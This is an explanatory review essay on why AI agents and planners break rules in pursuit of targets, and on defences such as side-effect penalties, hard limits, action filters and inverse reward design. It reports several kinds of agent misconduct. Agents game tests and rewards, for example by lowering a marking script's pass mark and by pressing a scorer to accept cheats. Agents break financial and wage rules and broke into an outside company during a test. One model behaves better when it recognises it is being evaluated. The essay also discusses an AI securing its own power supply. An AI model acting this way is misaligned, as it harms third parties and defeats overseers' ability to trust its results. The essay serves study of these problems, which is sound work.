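Every job has two versions, and neither instructs the agent to break a rule. The "mandated" version requires the outcome, for example by saying the agent must ensure a purchase order passes the budget audit. The "incentivised" version only describes the outcome as desirable, for example as "great but not mandatory". Four language models rated the runs from 0 to 5, except their own, and a median of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation for five of the models.

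| Model | All runs | Incentivised | Mandated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2 | 27.5 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8 | 56.4 | 69.2 |

Nine of the 12 models broke a rule in at least a quarter of their runs. Models broke rules only slightly more often when ordered to achieve the outcome than when given an incentive to. In the 473 cases where a model completed both versions of a job, the rates were 34% and 29%. In 30 of those cases, the model broke a rule only in the incentive version. The benchmark had no version without a target, so it doesn't measure how often the same agents would have broken the same rules with nothing to gain.

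Li and colleagues then asked each model to rate its own runs. Of the 298 runs that the panel had counted as violations, the model responsible also rated 247 (83%) as violations. Grok 4.20 did so for 46 of its 49. However, the rating prompt included a scoring guide that set a minimum score of 3 for any run in which the agent put the target ahead of the rules, and the models had no such guide while they were working. The ratings therefore show that most models could recognise a violation when prompted to look for it, but don't establish that they were aware of it during the run.

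Greater ability made models safer in one family and less safe in another. One task required at least 85% of students to pass an assessment. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the marking script, got 71% and stopped. The larger one read the script's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried lower ones until every student passed. Its more thorough search found a way to cheat that a less thorough one would have missed, as happens when a planner searches for longer. In the Qwen family, the larger model was usually safer, as it was with the CT scan.

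Small changes in setting also had a large effect. Agents that checked statistics for a journal submission broke rules in 66.7% of runs, compared with 4.5% for a very similar task about renewing a research grant. A model's overall rate therefore depends heavily on which 40 jobs the researchers wrote. Claude Opus 4.7 never broke a rule, but Li and colleagues calculate that its chance of failure on a new job of this kind could be as high as 8.8%. They also ran each version only once per model, and no human checked the ratings.

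### What happens when the target rises?

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 cases about managing investments, quoting market prices, advising clients and lending, setting wages, and pricing on a platform. An agent committed a violation if it broke a regulation, deceived someone, discriminated or misused private data. Violation rates ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

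The pressure to break a rule came from the agent's own performance objective alone, from a user who asked for the violation outright, or from a third party, such as a manager or client, who pushed for it. With only an objective, the models still broke rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of the cases where they acted. The effect of an outright request depended on the rule, as the ranges across the eight models show for two of the rules.

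| Rule | Objective only | User asks for the violation | Third party pushes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a single risky holding | 2–94% | 0% | 0–81% |
| Minimum wage | 0–25% | 44–100% | 0–77% |

Ling and colleagues stress the first row, where every model refused to exceed the limit when asked to, but several exceeded it unasked in pursuit of a return. The second row shows the opposite pattern, so these results don't support a general claim that incentives are more dangerous than bad instructions. They do show that an agent's refusal to break a rule on request is poor evidence that it will follow the rule when it has a target to meet.

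The most useful experiment runs for 30 periods, and the agent remembers earlier ones. The target gets harder after period 10 and again after period 20. In a matched control run, the target never changes. In the wage test, the final target is a monthly wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. All eight models paid legal wages for the first 20 periods. In the last ten, three still did, while the other five underpaid in 47% to 100% of their decisions. In the investment test, the average violation rate rose from zero in the first ten periods to 87.5% in the next ten, when no permitted trade could meet the target. No control run in either test contained a violation.

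This is the best evidence that a target can work like a cost. The agents had the same job, tools and rules in both runs, and only the target changed. They also switched suddenly, much as the delivery robot does when the collision penalty crosses its break-even point. An agent that respects a limit under an easy target may therefore be doing so only because it can meet the target without breaking the limit. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 had the two lowest violation rates on the separate cases, and both paid legal wages throughout, yet they exceeded the investment limit in at least 90% of decisions once the target required it.

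The parallel isn't exact, because an agent might read a wage target below the legal minimum as an instruction to pay less than the minimum, and a planner can't misunderstand its cost formula in that way. The reported violation rates also exclude cases where the agent took no action. When users asked GLM-5 for a wage below the minimum, it took no action 71% of the time, so its 57% violation rate applies only to the other 29% of cases.

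### How often do the newest models cheat?

Neither study includes the newest models. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) announced a public test of reward hacking. The best models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, had rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives individual rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra (the lowest it lists), 4.1% each for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

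These rates come from 25 scenarios. One cheat in 25 runs would be 4%, so a figure of 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scoring. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but helps little in predicting what the model will do in a different one. By the calculation that gives 8.8% for 40 jobs, a model that behaved perfectly in all 25 scenarios could still fail in up to about 14% of new ones. The choice of scenarios could easily explain the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, but the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is much too large for that.

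A low rate of cheating can also add up. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day. An agent that gets 100 chances a day and cheats on 0.8% of them would cheat about 24 times a month.

Models may behave better in tests than elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic workplace tests. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that GPT-6 Astra is also remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well to pass. This makes the size of the improvement hard to judge.

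Cheating on a test sometimes harms others. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an operation lasting several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the operation on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) describes long efforts to get the test's scorer to accept cheats. The agents harmed an outside company while pursuing a score that did not count its losses.

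### Letting the agent quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents are safer when told they can stop if they can't finish a task safely. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and a hidden risk. In one, a user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note lists two addresses and the transfer is irreversible.

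Each model ran under three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. A language model then rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Only offering the option raised safety by 0.17 on average. The stricter prompt raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. In planning terms, the offer adds a safe plan but doesn't make the risky ones less attractive. In the paper's Bitcoin example, the agent that is only offered the option notices that there are two addresses and sends the money to the first one anyway, while the agent given the stricter prompt stops and asks.

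The averages combine two quite different groups. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Among the six open-weight models, which mostly continued their tasks, safety rose by only about 0.15. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety rating rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o also became much safer, but its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85.

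An agent could abandon most of its work and remain as helpful as before, probably because each task contained a trap, so stopping was often best for the user. Most real tasks aren't like that, and the study doesn't show how often these agents would abandon a harmless one. It also didn't pressure them to hit a target, so it doesn't show whether permission to quit would have kept the trial recruiter honest.

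### Writing the constraints down first

In *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent starts each task by writing three to five specific safety constraints that its instructions left unsaid, such as "do not delete protected files". It then proposes several actions, combines the best ones and alters the worst. Another model, GPT-4o, picks the action that best balances safety and usefulness. If every candidate breaks a constraint, the system stops.

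In the first test, an agent rewrites tweets over several rounds to get more engagement, which tends to make them more toxic. With GPT-4, toxicity rose over the rounds in 76% of runs without the method and 37% with it. If toxicity changed only at random, it would rise in about half the runs, so the method seems to have removed the upward trend. The second test uses the same collection of risky tool tasks as the quitting study. With the method, the share of runs with unsafe behaviour fell from 22.22% to 6.99%, while helpfulness fell from 7.57 to 7.28.

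For GPT-4 with the full method, the paper reports an unsafe rate of 6.99% in its main comparison but 0.69% where it tests the method's parts separately, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. A much simpler prompt that puts safety ahead of the task did just as well on GPT-3.5 and left it more helpful, but did much worse on GPT-4. The models are also old. With three starting candidates, the full method made about 24 calls to a language model per task, compared with fewer than five without it.

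Most of the benefit probably comes from the list of constraints. With the list alone, GPT-4 behaved unsafely in 2.08% of runs, close to the 0.69% for the full method. But a list isn't always enough, because the agents in Li and colleagues' benchmark already had rules in their instructions and broke them when they couldn't otherwise reach the target. In those cases, stopping when no acceptable action is left may matter more, since the agent can then no longer break a rule to get a better score. The search step also depends on GPT-4o's judgement, and a longer search might find actions that GPT-4o overrates.

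### Habit, misreading or ignorance?

At least three things could explain why these agents take shortcuts, and each calls for a different fix. The agent may not understand the harm, it may misread what people want, or it may have learned a habit of pursuing the score during training.

Ignorance explains some cases. Qwen3.6-27B described the CT scan as "not necessary initially", which may have been an honest medical mistake. But ignorance doesn't easily explain the 83% of violations that models later recognised as violations, even though a scoring guide helped them do so.

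Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, distinguish between knowing a rule and following it. They told two models that a simulated bank prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger sums into smaller transfers. Llama 3.1 never suggested breaking the rules when it had no tools, but with a transfer tool it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was worded. In one example, it refused to send $2,000 when it could only reply in text, but sent two payments of $1,000 when it had the tool. Mistral 7B fits the pattern less well, since it gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases even without tools. Both are older open models, and refusing is easier when the model can't make the transfer anyway.

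It is more plausible that agents misread what people want. "We must ensure" a result sounds like an order, and an agent might conclude that its employer wants the result by any means. The large difference between the journal and grant tasks also suggests that agents infer what people expect from the setting. But if misreading fully explained the behavior, clearer instructions should mostly solve the problem. In a test included in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and the rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* likewise found that OpenAI's o3 often cheated after being told not to, and did so far more than the four other models tested.

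The strongest support for a learned habit comes from experiments that change the training. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, further training on examples of low-harm cheating raised successful cheating on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which makes it easier for a habit to carry over. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training prompts that allowed cheating greatly reduced this other misconduct, while strict warnings made it worse. What a model learns from a reward therefore seems to depend partly on how its instructions describe the rewarded behaviour.

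Counting only successful cheating may also understate how often agents try to cheat. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR first looked for cheating by o3 among unusually high scores. It found far more when it read every run of the affected tasks, because many attempts had failed.

These experiments show that training can produce such a habit, but not that it caused the violations in the two benchmarks. The studies by Li and colleagues and by Ling and colleagues tested finished models and did not compare versions from before and after a particular stage of training. Training's role in the Hugging Face incident is also unclear. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour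 and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

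## Do side-effect penalties and hard limits stop unsafe shortcuts?

Designers can try to prevent unsafe shortcuts without listing every possible harm. They can penalize the planner for any change the goal doesn't require, or rule out some plans no matter how much time they would save. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives a reason to try the penalty, because in it the loss disappears if the machine doesn't change anything its objective omits.

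Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a side effect as any real-world change that is caused by a plan but not explicitly specified in the goal. This includes harmless changes and changes that the planner's model fails to predict. They expect side effects to become a bigger problem as planners start to use learned models. An engineer who writes a planning model by hand usually writes the goal at the same time, so the two fit together, but someone who sets a goal for a learned model may not know which facts the model contains, or may expect the planner to fill in unstated wishes as another person would.

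### The truck that leaks oil

In an example from *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022), a robot truck has to cross a grid to a factory. It leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square. The goal says only that the truck must reach the factory, so it drives straight there and its trail blocks a beaver and a raccoon. The planner could instead minimise one of three things:

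- the number of facts the plan changes, such as "this square is clean";
- the number of goals that others could reach before the plan but not after it;
- the number of plans others already have that will no longer work.

Side-effect penalties and hard limits can favour different routes. Suppose a truck can choose between three routes, while a beaver wants to reach its pond and a raccoon wants to reach its den.

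| Route | Squares left oily | Goals cut off | Usual paths blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Northern detour | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Southern detour | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The direct route cuts the beaver off from its pond. The northern detour crosses both animals' usual paths, but the animals can walk around it. A planner that minimises changed facts picks the direct route, which does the most harm. A planner that minimises lost goals picks the northern detour if it breaks the tie by length. One that minimises blocked plans picks the southern detour.

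Suppose the truck can clean one square. If it drives directly and cleans the square on the beaver's usual path, it leaves four oily squares and blocks nobody. That is fewer oily squares than any of the three routes leaves, and none of those routes does better on the other two measures. But cleaning any of the five squares restores one fact, so a planner that only counts facts won't favor the square the beaver needs.

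An ordinary planner can minimise any of these measures if designers express it through "soft goals", which are conditions that a plan may miss for a penalty. To count changed facts, designers make the starting value of every fact a soft goal. They then use a standard technique, adding two bookkeeping actions for each soft goal, one of which the planner must take at the end. One action has a cost of 0 but is available only if the condition holds, and the other has a cost of 1 and is always available. The costs of the bookkeeping actions add up to the number of changed facts.

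To protect another agent's plan, the planner works backwards through that plan to find what must be true for it to succeed, a technique called regression. If the beaver's path crosses three squares, the soft goal is that all three are clean. To protect the agent's goal rather than a particular plan, designers can let the planner continue with the beaver's moves after the truck arrives. The planner then either finds the beaver a way to the pond without a penalty or incurs the penalty.

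A planner that treats a side effect as an ordinary cost will cause it whenever avoiding it costs more. If driving costs 1 per square and cutting off the beaver costs w, the direct route costs 5 + w and the northern detour costs 8, so the truck cuts off the beaver whenever w is below 3. Designers can set w too low, just as they can with the delivery robot's collision penalty. Klassen and colleagues say that their algorithms still need a way to deal with the ordinary costs of actions.

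### What a charge for change misses

None of this works if the model contains no facts about oil, because the direct route would then have no recorded side effects and the truck would take it. Klassen and colleagues built the wildlife model by hand and deliberately included oil. They hope general-purpose learned models will contain enough facts to reveal side effects nobody thought of, but this requires training methods that capture more of an action's effects than the current task needs.

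Counting changed facts also penalizes harmless changes. An opened door counts as much as an oily square, and the total depends on how the modeller divided up the world. Splitting each square into four would quadruple the penalty for the same spill. Measures based on other agents' goals avoid this problem, but somebody has to supply the goals. If nobody lists the fish in the pond, the penalty won't cover harm to them. Klassen and colleagues wrote the goals by hand and suggest learning them from data.

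Computing time is another obstacle. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) discusses penalties for losing the ability to reach other states. The simplest version checks every pair of states, so the work grows with the square of the number of states. Twenty squares that can each be clean or oily have about a million combinations, or about a trillion pairs. Another penalty needs less computation because it protects only the ability to return to the starting state. The paper proves that keeping this ability limits how much true reward an agent can lose, but the agent often can't keep it because some changes are irreversible.

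The same paper describes a way to infer people's wishes from the starting state. If a room contains unbroken vases, people must have taken care not to break them, so the agent should too. The agent cannot learn this way about harms that people never had to avoid, such as oil in a place where no truck has driven before.

The planner can also ask users which features of the world a plan may safely change, as in a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that Klassen and colleagues describe. The planner can then treat oily squares differently from opened doors, though its model still needs to contain both. Another method produces several very different plans and lets the user choose. A user who knows that the truck leaks could then choose a plan that avoids the spill, even if the model has no facts about oil. Choosing between plans takes more of the user's time, and would be impractical for each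 delivery in a warehouse that handles thousands a day.

### Four kinds of hard limit

A hard limit is a condition that a plan must meet, no matter how much it would save by breaking it. The delivery robot example illustrates how the main kinds differ. The robot can take the corridor, which takes 10 seconds and has a 2% risk of a collision, or the detour, which takes 14 seconds and has no collision risk.

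Designers can forbid the robot from using the corridor by deleting the corridor from its map. They then don't need to estimate the risk or choose a penalty. But the ban also applies at night, when the corridor is empty, and the robot can't deliver anything if the detour is closed.

**Ranking safety strictly above speed** means that the planner compares routes by risk and uses time only to break ties. Unlike an infinite penalty, this still lets the robot choose between routes that all carry some risk. But exact ties are rare, so if the detour had a risk of 1 in a million and a three-hour route had a risk of 0.9 in a million, the robot would take the three-hour route. No robot can estimate risks that precisely, so errors in the estimates would often decide the route. If staying in the dock counts as a plan, the robot will always choose it. Designers can avoid these results by treating all risks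 below some level as equal, but that amounts to setting an upper limit on risk.

**Bounding expected harm.** Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, use the standard formula:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here J_R(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total harm, and d is the harm budget. Designers don't have to decide how many seconds a collision is worth, but they must choose d, and the budget limits only the average harm.

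Suppose d is $1 of damage per trip, and the robot can choose between two new routes.

| Route | Nearly every trip | Rare event | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow hall | $0.95 to repaint a wall | None | $0.95 |
| Past the gas store | No damage | $80 million explosion, 1 trip in 100 million | $0.80 |

Both routes are within budget, and the gas store route looks safer. But a fleet that took it a million times a day would cause an explosion about every 100 days. Designers could add a separate limit on the chance of any damage above $10,000. To exclude the gas store route, they would have to set the limit below 1 in 100 million, and nobody could check such a small probability by watching a few thousand trips.

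A separate filter can check each action just before the robot carries it out and block the dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues call this "shielding" and list it among the defences for systems with learned world models. It can work even if the planner's cost formula is badly wrong, but it needs its own way to recognise danger. A filter that relies on the planner's world model will let through the same actions that the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

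### Why do plans press up against a limit?

When safer plans take longer, the fastest permitted plan uses all the risk that the limit allows. Otherwise, the planner could save time by taking a little more risk and still stay within the limit. Suppose the robot's average collision risk may not exceed 1% per trip. Always taking the corridor is too risky, but a robot that flips a coin to choose between the corridor and the detour has an average risk of exactly 1%. Its trips average 12 seconds, which is faster than always taking the detour.

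A plan right at the limit leaves no room for error. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people and a wider path takes longer. It will plan to pass at exactly 0.5 metres, and if its measurements are as likely to be too high as too low, it will come too close about half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, it would have to aim for about 0.65 metres to respect the limit on 99.9% of passes. Even this margin is too small if the planner tends to pick routes where it overestimates the distance.

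Gao and colleagues found a similar bias in agents that learn under a harm budget. Such an agent learns Q_C(s, a), an estimate of the total harm that will follow if it takes action a in state s. In one common method, an agent that exceeds its budget moves this estimate towards

c + γ min Q_C(s′, a′),

where c is the harm done by the current step, γ is the discount factor and the minimum is over all the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Because of the optimizer's curse, this minimum tends to be too low. It also feeds into the estimate for the state before, so the error spreads backwards. An action that earns a high reward and breaks the budget can then appear safe.

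Gao and colleagues compared the harm estimates of two established methods with the average harm over 1,000 simulated runs. Both methods consistently underestimated the harm. The proposed remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them, based on how similar the state is to its ten nearest neighbours in the memory. MICE gives this cost more weight when the harm estimates have been too low and less when they have been too high.

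Gao and colleagues tested MICE on simulated tasks such as steering around hazards and running without breaking a speed limit. It exceeded the harm budget much less than earlier methods did, with similar or higher rewards. On the running tasks, its average harm stayed within the budget throughout training. Adding a fixed amount to every estimate worked less well because it lowered the agent's rewards, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

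The agent has to enter unsafe states before it can remember them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from recorded data instead. Their guarantee is also weaker than a hard limit. After each update, the expected harm is at most

d − I + √(2φ) × γε/(1 − γ)²,

where I is the expected total of the extra costs, φ limits how much the policy can change in one update, and ε is the largest change in expected harm from following the new policy for one step. If γ is 0.99, then γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so the guarantee can permit far more harm than d unless the updates are tiny.

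These experiments used trained policies. A planner that gets its harm estimates from a critic trained this way would start with the same low estimates, and its search would favour the plans whose harm the critic underestimates most.

### A filter for actions that cannot be undone

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, tested a filter on a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a Moon base. A language model plans the work, and a separate program decides whether to carry out each step. The rover can't undo two of its actions. Removing a module from a unit that is still powered permanently damages the connector, and handing over cargo locks it into place.

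Every action has preconditions, such as an empty stand for the cargo. The AKR program allows a reversible action unless a precondition is known to be false. It allows an irreversible action only if every precondition is known to be true. When too little is known to decide, AKR orders the quickest set of measurements that will determine whether the action is allowed. Reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds. Asking Earth for permission takes 308.5 seconds, and the rover must send the request early enough for the reply to arrive before Earth sets. If no measurement can provide the answer in time, the rover stops.

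The paper's first theorem guarantees that if the measurements are right, AKR never starts an irreversible action with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the base's inventory is. AKR starts with a few trusted facts, such as the positions of equipment, and updates them only from measurements, never from the planner's output or the inventory. Correct measurements therefore keep all its facts true, including the preconditions of any irreversible action it allows. Engineers have to check the sensors and the list of preconditions, but they don't have to prove anything about the language model.

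The study compares AKR with rules from two earlier planners. The K-replanner rule requires known preconditions for every action, including reversible ones. The FF-Replan rule allows any action unless a precondition is known to be false. In the trials below, a simple search program did the planning and the measurements were always right. Huang and colleagues varied how often the planner and the inventory were wrong. An action is hazardous if it is irreversible and one of its preconditions is false. The times come from separate runs with the language model and a full physical simulation.

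| Rule | Trials with a hazardous action | Median time compared with the fastest successful run |
|---|---|---|
| AKR | 0 of 21,000 | 1.10 |
| K-replanner | 0 of 21,000 | 1.50 |
| FF-Replan | 4.5% to 8.3%, depending on the settings | 1.13 |

AKR and K-replanner treat irreversible actions the same way, which explains why neither did anything hazardous. K-replanner's extra caution about reversible actions added time without making the rover safer.

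FF-Replan's failures mostly came from missing checks. It took a hazardous action in 2,033 trials, including some with faulty measurements. In 1,405 of them, the rover had never checked the false precondition, and in 616 it had checked but got no clear answer. A wrong inventory entry caused the other 12. None of the false preconditions came from the planning errors the researchers deliberately introduced.

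The language model also skipped checks. In 58 runs with AKR, it proposed an irreversible action with an unknown precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. AKR withheld all 23. In 36 runs with FF-Replan, the rover carried out all 21 proposals of this kind, and eight were hazardous. Six of the eight were deliveries to an occupied stand, and each left the cargo on the ground.

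The 58 runs alone couldn't rule out a failure rate of about 6%, by the same calculation that gives 8.8% for 40 clean jobs. The theorem is much stronger evidence, but it assumes that the measurements are sound. When up to 2% of sensor readings were wrong, AKR took no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials. It took a hazardous action in 2 of 1,000 trials at an error rate of 5%, and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. The simulated rover's error rate was 0.72%, which seems comfortably low, but the trials treated sensor errors as independent. Low sunlight at the Moon's poles could make several readings wrong at once. Huang and colleagues plan to test such conditions next.

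The theorem also depends on what designers put on the lists. If they forget to require an empty stand, AKR will allow a delivery to an occupied one. An action labeled "reversible" may also turn out to be irreversible when it doesn't go as planned. Picking up and putting down items counted as reversible, but the rover dropped something in 10 of 196 attempts and couldn't pick it up off the ground. Five AKR runs failed because an item had come to rest where the rover couldn't retrieve it, a dead end that the filter hadn't prevented.

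### LeCun's guardrails

The computer scientist Yann LeCun wants to build safety into the planner's cost. His slides from a talk at Harvard (LeCun (2024)) call for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In his design, which LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, sets out, the planner predicts the state after each action and minimises

task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of the states along the way.

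A side-effect penalty can count damage along the way, which the *LeWorldModel* planner's cost cannot. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes a post in which LeCun names submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails. He would add many simple ones, such as not running people over.

LeCun's slides refer to guardrails both as costs and as safety constraints. If they are costs, a large enough benefit to the task can outweigh them, and if they are hard limits, plans will go right up to them. In both cases the planner applies them to predicted states, so a guardrail against hitting people has no effect on a plan if the world model wrongly predicts that the robot will miss everyone.

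LeCun (2023) suggests planning for either the average case or the worst case when the world is uncertain. Planning for the worst case ignores how likely each outcome is, so it can favor a riskier route. With a collision penalty of 500, the worst case in the delivery robot's corridor costs 510. If the detour had even a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision, its worst case would cost 514, and the robot would choose the corridor.

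Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that nobody knows how to write the most important guardrails. In his 2022 proposal, LeCun suggests that the hard-wired cost could include hunger, pain and curiosity, and social drives such as enjoying human company and disliking people's pain. Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity work against human control. If an AI has a high cost for a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, its lowest-cost plan may be to secure its own power supply. Byrnes thinks removing those drives wouldn't be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and many useful goals create the same incentive.

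The social drives are also hard to turn into code. LeCun's proposal doesn't explain how, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People rate video frames on questions such as "Is a human praising me right now?", and engineers train a scorer on the answers, freeze it and use it as part of the cost. An AI could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them drugs until they thank it. It might also find odd video textures that the scorer overrates. Byrnes expects the planner to exploit errors in the trainable critic too.

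LeCun wants the cost to be unchangeable so that the agent's behaviour doesn't drift, but this also preserves any mistakes in the cost. Tian and colleagues' experiments show that planners can find mistakes in a learned model, so that part of Byrnes's objection has some experimental support. His scenario of the drugged patients is much more speculative, because it relies on his guess at the design and requires an AI far more capable than any planner in those experiments. The objection is also weaker against a simple guardrail that engineers can test, such as not running people over.

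One reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes an "Altruism Controller". It would track how much social and self-interested drives usually contribute to the agent's plans, and make the agent plan again if self-interest played an unusually large part. The reply concedes that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. It also suggests adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan meets the standards of fields such as ethics and physics. A commenter answered that they would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted.

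Byrnes accepts that LeCun's paper is an early sketch, but thinks this problem is important enough to stop the rest of the research until someone solves it.

### The nearest unblocked plan

Suppose designers forbid the delivery robot's corridor because of its blind doorway. If the next-fastest route is a parallel corridor with a similar doorway, the robot will take that one instead. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that this will keep happening, because when designers block the best-scoring plan, the new best plan is often a very similar one that just avoids the ban.

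Its main example is an AI that tries to make people happy and plans to give them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it starts designing a new one. They forbid it to administer drugs at all, and it considers paying people to do so. After each fix the AI behaves well until it becomes capable enough to think of another option. Eventually it can also stop anyone from changing its goals.

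The argument applies only when the AI searches for whatever scores best, it has too many options for anyone to check them all, and its designers can't write down exactly what they value. In a building with six routes, designers can inspect every one and forbid the bad ones, so the argument doesn't apply. It does apply to a robot that can move anywhere in a room, because there is always a permitted position just outside a forbidden zone. People do something similar when they obey the letter of a new law but not its spirit.

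A commenter called Paul replied that an objective with makeshift penalties is so clearly unworkable that reasonable people won't build advanced AI that way. He would avoid any system that maximises an explicitly written goal. The page's author expected that even Paul's alternative would end up searching for a maximum at some point. Paul's prediction looks too optimistic for today's planners, because the teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had all patched their driving rewards by trial and error. But he was predicting how people would build much more advanced systems, and designers may be more careful with those.

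A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes an early case of the pattern in Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed to block its strategy, Eurisko found a similar one that was still legal.

The post discusses whether an AI could learn from examples of such fixes to infer other restrictions people would want, including quite different ones such as not imprisoning children. It leaves the question open, partly because the AI might learn to manipulate people instead. Another commenter on the post thought the problem was overstated because the people who fix today's systems know them well enough to write fairly general fixes.

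Arbital recommends allowing only approved kinds of plan instead of forbidding bad ones. Huang and colleagues' results offer some support for this. When the measurements were right, FF-Replan took hazardous actions and AKR did not. FF-Replan allows an action unless there is a known objection, while AKR allows an irreversible action only after checking that all its conditions hold.

Requiring approval for everything can also leave an agent unable to act. Under the K-replanner rule, 319 trials ended with the rover unsure what, if anything, its gripper was holding. It needed an empty gripper to read a serial plate, but it couldn't put an item down without first confirming that the stand was free. The researchers examined 30 of these situations and found that no permitted plan existed in 29. AKR avoided this by letting the rover try to put the item down, an action it could normally reverse.

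## Can a planner be made to distrust its own cost?

A filter like AKR depends on engineers having listed the right preconditions, and a side-effect penalty depends on the model recording what gets damaged. Designers who suspect they have missed something can also build a planner that allows for mistakes in its own cost. Researchers have tried four ways to do this. The planner can infer what its designers meant, penalize uncertain predictions, or search less hard for the best plan. Engineers can also train its world model on plans whose outcomes it is likely to predict wrongly.

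### What did the designers mean?

Engineers write a cost formula with certain situations in mind and check that it works there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the formula as evidence about what the engineers wanted in those situations. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which her formula doesn't cover.

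The method assumes that people tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the trial maps:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

Here w̃ is the list of weights that Alice wrote, one for each kind of terrain, and w* is the list that would express what she really wants. The list φ̃ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows w̃ on a trial map. So w*·φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour, and β is higher the better Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about what she wants:

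P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) ÷ Z(w*),

where P(w*) is what the robot believed beforehand and Z(w*) adds up the exponential term over every reward Alice could have written. An exact Z would require solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

The trial maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes. Changing the lava weight in w* therefore changes neither the exponential term nor Z. The robot learns about dirt and grass from her formula, but its belief about lava does not change.

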